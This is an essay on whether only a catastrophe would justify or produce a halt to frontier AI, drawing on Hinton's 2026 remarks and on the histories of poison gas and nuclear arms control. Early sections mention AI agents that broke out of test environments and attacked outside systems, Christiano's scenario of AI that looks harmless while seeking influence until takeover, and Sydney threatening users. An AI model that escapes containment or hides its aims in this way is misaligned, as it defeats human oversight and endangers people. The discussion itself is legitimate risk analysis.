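# Does It Take a Catastrophe to Justify Halting AI? Evidence from Earlier Technologies

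## Two questions in one: what would justify a halt, and what would bring one about

Some researchers and campaigners propose a halt to artificial intelligence that would stop all leading developers from building more capable systems for as long as the danger from those systems lasts. The halt would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time, but not to spam filters or chess programs. Supporters fear that people will use frontier systems for attacks. They also fear loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. By November 2026, no government had ordered a halt. Many people, including some who want a halt, expect one only after a catastrophe, either a major war or a large disaster caused by AI.

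In a Guardian interview of 3 November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton said he expected an AI "Chernobyl" before the end of 2027. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies today's neural networks, and he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He thought such an event "may be enough to make people really pay attention" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). His examples were an AI-driven attack on power generation that causes a huge brownout and, according to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*, an outage that disrupts the financial system for a week. He thought that people would recover and that world leaders, except Donald Trump, would finally take notice.

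Later in November he told Channel 4 News much the same. According to Dir.bg's *Кръстникът на AI*, a Bulgarian report on that interview, he said that the world has not had its AI Chernobyl yet but will, and that people may then see sense. In his view, the world has already had an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. He meant the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked outside computer systems.

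"May be enough" means that a disaster could suffice, but leaves open whether something smaller could too. Press reports soon made the claim stronger. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* (2026) ran under the line "it may take a major catastrophe before AI gets regulated", and *«Крестный отец» ИИ*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports Hinton as saying that perhaps only such an incident would make humanity take the risk seriously. The change from "enough" to "only" matters because, if only a disaster would work, efforts to persuade people before one are more or less wasted.

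### The political claim and the claim about justification

Even the stronger version has two readings. It could mean that nothing less than a catastrophe would bring about a halt, which is a claim about politics, or that nothing less would justify one, which is a claim about evidence and values.

Suppose a road junction has no traffic light. The town's engineers have counted the near-collisions and worked out that a light is worth its price, but the council won't pay for one until somebody dies there. The light is already justified, even though it will take a death to get it built. Across town, near a councillor's home, a quiet junction with good sight lines gets a light after two angry letters. Only a run of crashes would have justified a light there, and there had been no crashes.

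Hinton's position shows the same gap. He thinks a disaster may be what finally moves leaders, but he is not waiting for one to justify a halt. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports that he told CNN it would be "foolish" to go on building such systems before people know how to live alongside them. He also told the Guardian that AI companies, like drug companies, should have to show an independent authority, with good statistical evidence, that a model does more good than harm before they release it. He cited thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, and said regulators learned from it not to rely on lawsuits after the fact. If his inference from this older catastrophe is sound, harm in one industry can justify precautions in another before anyone is harmed there.

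In practice, the two claims reinforce each other. If enough ministers believe that only a disaster could justify a halt, then only a disaster will bring one about. Conversely, an adviser who thinks a halt is impossible this year has little reason to ask whether the evidence already warrants one.

### What people might stop, and what might make them

A halt is the most demanding kind of restraint, which covers any deliberate decision to slow, limit, stop or give up a technology that someone had reason to pursue. A pause is a stop of stated or short length, usually voluntary, after which work is meant to resume. A moratorium is an agreed stop that lasts until stated conditions are met. A ban is a legal prohibition with no end date or condition for ending, and it may cover making a thing, owning it or only using it. A halt to AI could take the legal form of a moratorium or a ban, but it differs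 from other measures in that it has to bind every leading developer.

Hinton alone has endorsed several of these measures. His remark to CNN amounts to a call for a moratorium that could not end until AI was understood. The drug-style authority would be a licensing rule, under which development could continue but release would require proof. Kommersant recalls that he earlier urged governments to ban the development of extremely powerful systems. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, places him among those who simply want to slow everything down. Some of these measures are far more burdensome than others, so evidence that would justify one may not justify another. The political conditions needed to bring them about may differ too. We can learn little about what would halt work at every company from a fright that leads one company to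 pause for two weeks, and the political claim could easily be false of pauses but true of halts.

Four kinds of event might prompt restraint. The first is actual harm, as at Chernobyl in 1986. The second is a near miss, in which a catastrophe almost happened. Three Mile Island comes close to this, because part of the reactor core melted but the containment building kept most of the radiation in. The third is a demonstration, which shows that somebody can now do something and may hurt nobody. When the Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik into orbit in 1957, Americans learned what Soviet rockets could do and responded by spending more on their own, so alarm does not always lead to restraint. The fourth is a scientific finding, which identifies a danger by measurement or calculation before anyone has felt its effects. Only large-scale harm counts as a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, so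 the political claim fails wherever the trigger, meaning the event that actually set restraint in motion, was a near miss, a demonstration or a finding.

### Warning shots, and whether the idea is circular

People who work on AI risk call an event that alerts others to the danger a "warning shot". An early use of the term is in *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center. He does not define it. He describes a world that hands more and more of its work to automated systems, some of which occasionally fail badly. An automated corporation, for instance, might take the money and run. People would broadly understand that something is wrong, but they would struggle to judge how large the overall risk is, and the remedies might be expensive, so society may not manage a response "until we have a clear warning shot".

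Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may get no medium-sized ones at all. In his scenario, some AI systems have learned to seek influence, and they do best by being useful and looking harmless until people could no longer recover from a general failure. Small accidents could then be followed directly by the worst one, without the middling accidents that optimists expect in between. It is disputed whether real systems would behave this way, and Christiano says he does not know how often influence-seeking would arise. If they did, the first event large enough to bring about a halt might also make a halt impossible to carry out. More recently, Linda Ikeji's Blog's *AI could wipe out humans in the next three years* (2026) reports that in a lecture in Toronto on 16 November he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If he is right, there would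 be little time for support for a halt to build after smaller accidents.

Later writers disagreed about what the term means. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves it for a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) by raising concern about future catastrophes. It calls an event that merely raises concern a "warning sign", and a warning sign that makes the danger common knowledge a "fire alarm". The essayist Gwern Branwen takes nearly the reverse view in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, where he says that nothing bad happens in a warning shot, by definition, and that people would call it a disaster if something did. The most workable definition lies between the two, with a warning shot being an event short of the feared catastrophe that makes people take the larger danger seriously.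 Hinton's week without payments would be terrible but would still qualify, because the thing he fears most is much larger.

Gwern's more fundamental objection is that the definition is "viciously circular", because people who ask for a warning shot are saying that they will be convinced of the risk by an event that convinces them of it. Whether something was a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His main example is Sydney, the persona of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023, which threatened users. Some people saw an early case of a system turning hostile, while others saw a bug, which Microsoft patched, and then a joke, which they set to music. Gwern thinks people will normally see early cases this way, since a weak system that tries to deceive or threaten people will do it badly, and people will find that funny, as they do when a small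 child tries it.

Near misses are ambiguous in the same way. People can conclude that disaster came close, that the safeguards worked, or that the danger was never real. Gwern notes that some people cite the nuclear close calls of the Cold War as proof of danger, while others cite them as proof of safety because none of them destroyed a city. He also points to industrial accidents, where investigators nearly always find earlier warnings that staff had learned to live with because no accident had followed.

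The objection succeeds against one common use of "warning shot". If the term means an event that changes minds, then "a warning shot will change minds" is true by definition and predicts nothing. But an event can still warn people if they say beforehand which observation would change their view, and then check whether it has occurred. The objection is also weaker against large harms than against small ones, since nobody would dismiss a week without banks as trivial. Even after a large harm, though, people need some idea of the cause. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion site to a 2025 book that argues against building superhuman AI, compares today's developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad and do not know that mercury is the poison. The alchemists have seen plenty of harm but lack attribution, the step of establishing what caused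 it.

### Policy windows

Political scientists have a less dramatic account of how a shock turns into law. John Kingdon set it out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on his interviews with officials and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s. He described three processes that run more or less separately. Officials come to recognise some conditions as problems. Specialists develop proposals, often for years and often before anyone has a use for them. Elections, lobbying and the public mood make politicians more or less willing to act. Large changes pass when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, and somebody connects them. Kingdon called this brief opportunity a policy window.

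Thalidomide is again an example. Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill was already before the US Congress, and faring poorly, when the news about thalidomide reached the American public in July 1962. Congress passed a strengthened version that October. Thalidomide's problem was that it was unsafe, but the law required companies, among other things, to prove that their drugs work, because Congress acted on the proposal it already had.

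On this account, a disaster is one of several things that can open a window, along with a change of government or a slow shift in an indicator that officials watch. A disaster is not enough by itself, since there may be no proposal ready or no politician willing to act. *preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, similarly argues that pauses and mandatory oversight "may become discussable only after a concrete incident". Discussion is a lower bar than adoption, and AI seems to have cleared it already without a disaster like Chernobyl. By November 2026, TechRadar had reported that politicians, company heads and AI scientists had argued for an international slowdown.

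### Where people stand

Those who think that a halt requires a disaster, and that one will come, see the time before it as, at best, a chance to prepare. The press read this view into Hinton's interview. Others think waiting is reckless because the warning may be unclear, as the *If Anyone Builds It* site argues, or may never come in a form people could survive, as Christiano's scenario implies. They can fully accept the political claim that only a disaster would bring about a halt and still think that waiting for one is a terrible plan.

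Another group denies the political claim, arguing that governments and scientists have restrained technologies on weaker evidence before and could do so again. The remaining camp thinks a halt would be wrong or futile even after a disaster. Hinton once came close to this view. Fortune (2023) reported that he considered a pause unrealistic because China would not stop, and that he favoured continuing for the sake of the benefits. Trump makes a related case when he presents AI as a race that the United States must win. Neither man was speaking about the aftermath of a catastrophe, but the same reasoning would apply, because a rival would still have a motive to continue. Kennedy reports that Hinton now doubts the argument about China.

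History can test the political claim much better than the claim about justification, since people sometimes stop things for bad reasons and carry on with things they should have stopped. States banned poison gas, used it in a world war and banned it again, so that case tests whether a catastrophe produces restraint that foresight could not. The nuclear case tests whether a disaster is enough, because the main treaties came only in the 1960s, long after Hiroshima. Biological weapons test whether a disaster is necessary, because governments gave them up without one. The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974-75 tests whether scientists will stop their own work over a hypothetical danger, and for how long. Ozone-depleting chemicals test whether measurements can prompt restraint as a disaster might. The public resisted both nuclear power and solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by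 reflecting sunlight, but only nuclear power had accidents, so comparing them helps to show how much difference accidents make. The record of AI from 2023 to 2026 tests what warnings and real incidents, none of them catastrophic, have so far been able to stop.

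## Poison gas: banned, used in a world war, and banned again

If major wars make states give up technologies, the effect should be easy to see with poison gas, which states had already banned before the First World War.

The earlier ban came out of a peace conference at The Hague on 29 July 1899. The agreement, which the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, banned the parties from using projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. It applied only in wars between parties and stopped applying once a state outside the agreement joined the fighting. No army had such a projectile yet. The political scientists Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates agreed largely because they did not think the ban mattered much. Governments therefore restrained this weapon before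 it had hurt anyone, but they gave up nothing to do so.

### Ypres and the German defence

German forces tried chemical shells on the Western Front in October 1914 and against the Russians in January 1915, but neither attempt worked (*Gas Warfare*, 1914-1918-online encyclopedia). On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, they instead opened almost 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry over 160 tons of chlorine towards French colonial troops, who had no protection. Over 1,000 of the French troops died, according to Scientific American's *A War of Poison Gas, 1915*, and the rest fled.

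Germany turned to gas because of the deadlock in the trenches. Mattox's *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* cites General Erich von Falkenhayn, the head of the German General Staff, who wanted gas because ordinary weapons "often failed completely" there. Gas also put little strain on German industry.

Germany's lawyers pointed out that the declaration covered only projectiles, and the chlorine had come from cylinders. In the House of Commons on 18 May, the minister Harold Tennant accepted that reading of the words but said the drafters had obviously meant to stop the spreading of gas by any means (Hansard, 1915). A separate Hague rule against poison and poisoned weapons was also not limited to projectiles. In June an official press report, the *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915), accused France of hypocrisy and printed a French War Ministry memo from February as proof that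 France had used gas first. France did have tear-gas munitions by then, but nothing like a cloud of chlorine. German officials also said that gas was no more cruel than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. That is an argument against having a ban at all, and officers and politicians in the Allied countries went on making it for years.

Rudolf Binding, a German officer, wrote in his diary that the world would "rage about it at first and then imitate us". British troops released chlorine at Loos that September. The British general Charles Ferguson called gas a cowardly form of warfare, but he thought Britain could not win if it refused to copy the enemy's weapons. The declaration had no inspectors and no penalties, so the only way to punish a breach was to retaliate with more gas.

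By the end of the war, gas had caused about 1.29 million casualties, according to the figures Mattox uses. About 93 per cent of them survived, and the roughly 90,000 who died made up about one in a hundred of the soldiers killed in the war. Gas caused horror far out of proportion to the number of soldiers it killed. Ernest Shepard, a British sergeant major who lived through an early attack, wrote that his regiment would have minded less if it had lost as many men while actually fighting, but "our dear boys died like rats in a trap". Harry Gilchrist, the colonel who wrote the US Army's official comparison of casualties in 1928, saw the low death rate as an advantage. He thought a weapon that wounds is more useful than one that kills, because every wounded soldier needs four or five people to look after him.

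### From revulsion to the Geneva Protocol

The victors' revulsion at gas was selective. In 1919 the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make or own chemical weapons. That same year, according to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), British forces used a new gas device against the Bolsheviks in Russia, and Winston Churchill complained of "this squeamishness about the use of gas". When Britain asked the military advisers of the new League of Nations about gas in 1920, they called it fundamentally cruel, "though not more so than certain other methods". The great powers had little desire to take the matter further, as Zanders shows in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025).

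Public opinion kept the effort to ban poison gas going. At a naval conference in Washington in 1921-22, a committee of experts concluded that the only workable limit was a ban on gas attacks against cities. The American delegation overrode the committee and obtained a complete ban on the use of gas. The ban never took effect, because France objected to the same treaty's rules on submarines.

Much of the public's fear was about the next war. Military writers predicted that fleets of aircraft would drench cities in gas, which nobody had done before. Price and Tannenwald trace much of the alarm to lobbyists, since chemical companies wanted tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid being closed in peacetime, so both exaggerated what gas could do. Opponents of gas repeated the same claims, and the lobbying ended up helping the case for a ban.

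The ban was almost a procedural accident. In May 1925, at a League conference on the arms trade in Geneva, the United States proposed to forbid exports of poison gas. Countries with no chemical industry objected that they would be helpless against neighbours who had one. Delegates also could not work out how to tell a war gas from an industrial chemical. A ban on use avoided both problems, and delegates took the wording from the Washington treaty. They added germ warfare at Poland's request and signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June, six weeks after the conference opened. A text already existed when the chance came, much as John Kingdon would have predicted.

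The 1899 declaration helped too. Price and Tannenwald doubt that the later agreements would have been possible without it, because delegates could tell themselves they were only restating an old rule. Zanders' account suggests some caution, since the conference's legal committee could not agree that international law already forbade gas. By 1925 the declaration was weak as law, but it still served as a precedent.

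The Protocol, barely a page long, bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their development, production or storage. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Geneva Protocol*, notes that it has no means of verification. The parties made their promises only to each other, and many added reservations ending the promise if an enemy, or an enemy's ally, broke it. These reservations reduced the Protocol to a promise not to use gas first. The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975.

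Ten years after Ypres, the war had helped to produce a rule against using gas first, but nothing close to a halt. States kept researching and stockpiling gas between the wars, and in 1936 a German chemist looking for insecticides discovered tabun, the first nerve agent. Nerve agents are far deadlier than chlorine.

### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Almost everyone expected gas in the next war, and the main European armies prepared for it. Britain and Germany exchanged promises not to use it first. Germany murdered people with gas in its extermination camps, but neither country used it on the battlefield, and historians still disagree about why.

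Fear of retaliation is the usual answer. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied policy, describes gas as a constant consideration in Western strategy, with enemy use as the trigger. This explanation fits the exceptions well. Italy gassed the Ethiopians in 1935-36 and Japan gassed the Chinese, and neither victim could reply in kind. It also fits what American soldiers thought. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of enlisted men in Hawaii, in which 24 per cent favoured using gas on Japan first and 67 per cent favoured it only in retaliation, which is roughly what the Protocol and its reservations allowed.

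But fear of retaliation does not explain why the United States did not use gas against Japan in the Pacific. Price and Tannenwald point out that Japan could not have threatened the United States with gas, and that gas would have been very effective against soldiers dug into caves and tunnels. American troops used flamethrowers on them instead. It is also not obvious why governments would have feared gas more than the firebombs they dropped on each other's cities.

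Another explanation is that gas is a poor weapon. The military history blog ACOUP argues in *Collections* (2020) that modern armies do without chemical weapons because "they don't work" within modern tactics. Wind can blow the gas back, masks blunt its effect, and it is dangerous to store and move. This view would also explain the use of gas in Ethiopia, since gas works best against people without masks. Germany had practical problems too. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) mentions a shortage of raw materials and new agents that were not ready to fire. But not all decision-makers thought gas was useless. British officers who watched spray trials in December 1939 concluded that they had "a potential weapon of great value".

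Jeffrey Legro, a political scientist, thinks the answer lies in what each military believed about how to fight. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), he looks at accidents, of which there were many. They are a clever test because each one gave both sides an excuse to escalate if they wanted one. Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge in 1939 and killed several Germans, but the German army concluded that the Polish command had not ordered it. In 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard burns, but their superiors found the evidence insufficient. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in the Italian port of Bari, and gas spread through the harbour and over the town. The raid and its aftermath killed some 1,000 civilians, as well as soldiers, and the Allies tried to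 hide the cause.

By contrast, on the night of 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers overshot their targets and hit London by mistake. They killed four people, and Britain sent about a hundred bombers to Berlin the next day. Legro argues that gas was treated differently because the Royal Air Force believed in bombing cities, whereas no important branch of either military believed in gas. British officers associated it with meddling chemists, and German officers thought it would slow down their tanks. Fear of retaliation could explain some of the restraint over gas. It explains less well why the British chiefs of staff still would not accept the evidence that Japan had used gas in China in 1944, when Japan no longer threatened India with it.

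Price and Tannenwald put more weight on the moral norm against gas. They argue that armies were unprepared for gas partly because decades of condemnation had kept it from becoming an ordinary weapon, so unpreparedness doesn't rule out a moral explanation. They also cite wars in which gas went unused even though there was no threat of retaliation in kind, such as Korea and Algeria. Their list includes Vietnam, which is a stretch, since American forces used large quantities of tear gas there. The norm did not protect all peoples equally. Italy defended its use of gas in Ethiopia by saying that Ethiopia was not a civilised nation, and the European powers had long treated colonial wars as a separate category.

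The threat of retaliation best explains who was attacked with gas, and Legro best explains why so many accidents did not escalate into gas warfare. The effect of the norm against gas is harder to isolate, because the norm may have shaped the armies' habits in the first place. All of these explanations trace back to the First World War, though its lesson was partly the practical one that gas had not won the war for the officers who tried it.

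Poison gas offers limited evidence about AI because armies could replace it with high explosive and lose little. Restraint was therefore easy by the standards of a world war, yet states refrained only from using gas, not from producing or stockpiling it. We cannot learn from this case whether states would give up something they thought would decide a war, or whether a catastrophe would change their minds about it.

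### Halabja and the ban on possession

The Protocol was still the main rule on gas when Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. Iraq used gas for years but admitted it only in the last year of the war, when it claimed to support the general ban but said it had acted in self-defence. On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft dropped chemical weapons on Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops had just entered, killing between 3,200 and 5,000 people, most of them civilians. Journalists filmed the massacre, but governments with reasons to protect Iraq still left the blame vague. The US government suggested that Iran shared it, and in May the UN Security Council condemned the use of gas in the war without naming Iraq.

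Halabja added urgency to talks that had already gone on for years. Diplomats had dealt with germ weapons separately, banning them in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and the United States had proposed a full draft treaty on chemical weapons in 1984. The end of the Cold War probably did more than Halabja to bring the talks to a conclusion, since the two countries with the largest stocks of chemical weapons agreed in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris on 13 January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997.

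The 1993 treaty was signed nearly 78 years after Ypres. A ban on use had taken ten years, and the only earlier bans on possession were of the kind that Versailles imposed on a defeated enemy. The First World War began the tradition that the treaty completed, but it can hardly count as the trigger, because the delay was so long and included another world war. Halabja, less than five years before the signing, is a more plausible trigger, but only as one cause among several.

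Members of the Convention undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, own or use chemical weapons, so one state's breach no longer frees the others. The Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so a factory may keep a toxic chemical for peaceful work in amounts suited to that work. This avoids the problem that the delegates of 1925 could not solve. Members declare their stocks and plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors watch the destruction of weapons and visit commercial factories. Any member can also demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, although none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles, which had totalled more than 72,000 tonnes worldwide.

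The ban has been harder to enforce against undeclared weapons. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. Under threat of American strikes, Syria joined the Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the attack was strengthening the norm, since both sides in the war denied using gas and most of the world was outraged. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* is more sceptical, because the threatened strikes never came and prosecutions looked unlikely. Later events favour the sceptics on enforcement. OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force for further attacks. Several of the later Syrian attacks used chlorine, which any country may keep for treating water. In 2018 Britain accused Russia, also a member of the Convention, of using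 a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury.

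## Nuclear weapons: from Hiroshima to the test ban and the non-proliferation treaty

States expected the atomic bomb, unlike gas, to decide a war. American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Estimates of the dead by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. This catastrophe was not enough to halt the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to agree on their first major nuclear treaty, which only limited where they could test.

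### International ownership of the atom

Governments responded to Hiroshima by seeking international control of atomic energy. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for it in November 1945, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to propose a system. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out how rare it was for influential people in the only country with the bomb to seriously consider giving it up.

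The idea of international control predated Hiroshima. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it. Bohr thought his meeting with Roosevelt had gone well, but it mainly left the impression that he might be a security risk. The bombings helped his idea get the hearing he had been unable to get for it, and by December 1945 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, was presenting a plan for international control to the Soviets in Moscow. Horror at the bombings was only part of the reason. Byrnes, at first a hawk, changed his mind after he found that having the bomb did not make the Soviets any easier to negotiate with.

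A detailed scheme followed in March 1946. Five consultants to the State Department wrote it, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. The consultants recalled in the report that they began far apart and expected only to list options, but agreed on the essentials of a plan after weeks of study.

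The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspectors could not police a world of national atomic industries, because much of the same equipment serves for power and for bombs. It proposed giving the dangerous work to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the refineries and the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which experts at the time wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb. The Authority would spread its plants around the world so that, if the system broke down and governments seized whatever was on their soil, no country would be far ahead.

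The United States would hand over its secrets in stages, starting with what other governments needed in order to judge the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this first release might save a well-equipped country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme. Most of the remaining science would follow once the Authority existed, then the industrial know-how, and finally the design of the bomb itself. Physical control would pass to the Authority in a similar order, from mines to factories to explosives. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, and the committee wrote that neither proposing the plan nor launching the Authority would require it to stop.

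### Who would disarm first

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch doubted that fear of the weapons could replace a treaty. "The terror created by weapons has never stopped man from employing them," he told the UN commission on 14 June 1946 (*The Baruch Plan*, Atomic Archive). He kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous work but gave private industry a larger part in mining and refining. He also wanted the Authority to survey the world's uranium and thorium early on.

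Baruch also wanted swift and certain penalties, and he wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator. The Acheson-Lilienthal scheme, as Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it, had relied more on openness and cooperation than on quick penalties. Baruch wanted these changes because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the whole system was working, with the punishments in place.

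Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All states would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any bombs, so it alone would have to disarm. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The order of steps mattered more than the veto, though the delegates spent much of their time on it. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann saw that the veto was close to irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and no voting rule could prevent them. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, thought the real unfairness was in the order of steps. In his view, the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and Baruch was asking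 them to reveal both before the United States decided whether to proceed.

On 31 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood was effectively a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had so many causes that removing one or two would not have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945, and historians think he was unlikely to accept any form of control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Soviet papers in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely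 but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

American support was also weak. The US Army was shrinking while the Soviet army in Europe remained large, so officials wanted the bomb to make up the difference. Many were also sure that the Soviet Union was years away from building its own. In 1948, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, published a comparison of American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to an oxcart. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

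A few people proposed stopping the Soviet bomb by force. Several American generals favoured a preventive war, and a listener remembered the philosopher Bertrand Russell arguing that attacking before the Soviets had the bomb was the only way to avoid a far worse war later. The American public did not want such a war. The United States also had just 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and poor information about targets.

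Hiroshima therefore gave governments a reason to control nuclear weapons and a reason to possess them. After the bombing, Stalin sped up his project and Britain restarted its own. When one side inflicts a catastrophe on another and then wins the war, other governments have more reason to want the weapon. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a war to frighten governments out of a technology. Zaidi and Dafoe list some ways history might have gone differently, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the United States and the Soviet Union had been roughly equal in power, as they later became.

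### The hydrogen bomb: restraint proposed and refused

The Soviet test was a demonstration rather than a disaster, and it showed the Americans that their monopoly was over. In *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) told Truman that the Atomic Energy Commission, which he now chaired, had been reviewing its whole programme since the test was discovered. The most important question was whether to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, in which an ordinary atomic bomb would ignite a mass of heavy hydrogen. The Commission expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

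The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, who met on 29 and 30 October 1949 with Oppenheimer in the chair. None of the eight members present endorsed a crash programme. They thought it had a better than even chance of success within five years, so doubts about feasibility were not the main reason they advised against it. The General Advisory Committee (1949) objected that the bomb's power had no upper limit, because heavy hydrogen is cheap and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion. They thought a weapon that could wreck hundreds of square miles could only be for killing civilians in vast numbers, and the majority wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They also worried that radioactivity from a few large bombs could do harm around the world.

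The committee also argued that American work on a hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from building one, though they might build it even if the United States held back. If the Soviets built and used one, the United States could answer with its large stock of atomic bombs. The committee still supported atomic weapons, and in the same report it asked for more bomb material and for atomic weapons suited to the battlefield.

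Six members wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who called it "an evil thing considered in any light", preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They noted that such a pledge might not need inspectors, whereas Baruch's plan had needed access to every uranium mine in the Soviet Union. Nobody could be confident that a hydrogen bomb would work without exploding one, and other countries could probably detect the explosion from a distance.

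The five commissioners then split three to two against going ahead. Gordon Dean, in the minority, thought a public renunciation might give the Soviets a monopoly, and would alarm Western Europe and have no good effect on the Kremlin. He and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow in secret and to go ahead if that failed. Henry Smyth, in the majority, replied in effect that a decision to wait is easier to reverse than a decision to build.

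Truman sided with those who wanted to build the hydrogen bomb. People at the final meeting recalled that he asked whether the Russians could make the bomb, was told they could, and decided in a few minutes. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, would continue "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved" (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). This reversed the usual terms of a moratorium, because work would continue until governments met a condition. As of late 2026, they have not met it.

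On paper, Truman had ordered only a programme to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of strategy that he commissioned the same day, quotes an adviser's question about whether even that would prejudge the larger decision. It was almost bound to, because the scientists had already explained that the only way to prove the bomb feasible was to build and explode one. According to Foster's *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Truman's letter also told officials to develop the bomb's casing and the aircraft for it at the same time.

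Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's opposition appeared in hindsight to have been basically correct. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness. They could both be right. The Soviets would probably have gone ahead, but the United States had so many atomic bombs that it could probably have waited safely to see what happened. A president who waited would still have been blamed if that judgement proved wrong.

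The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in November 1955. The stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Castle Bravo and the fallout scare

On 1 March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but it was 15 megatons, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it added greatly to the explosion.

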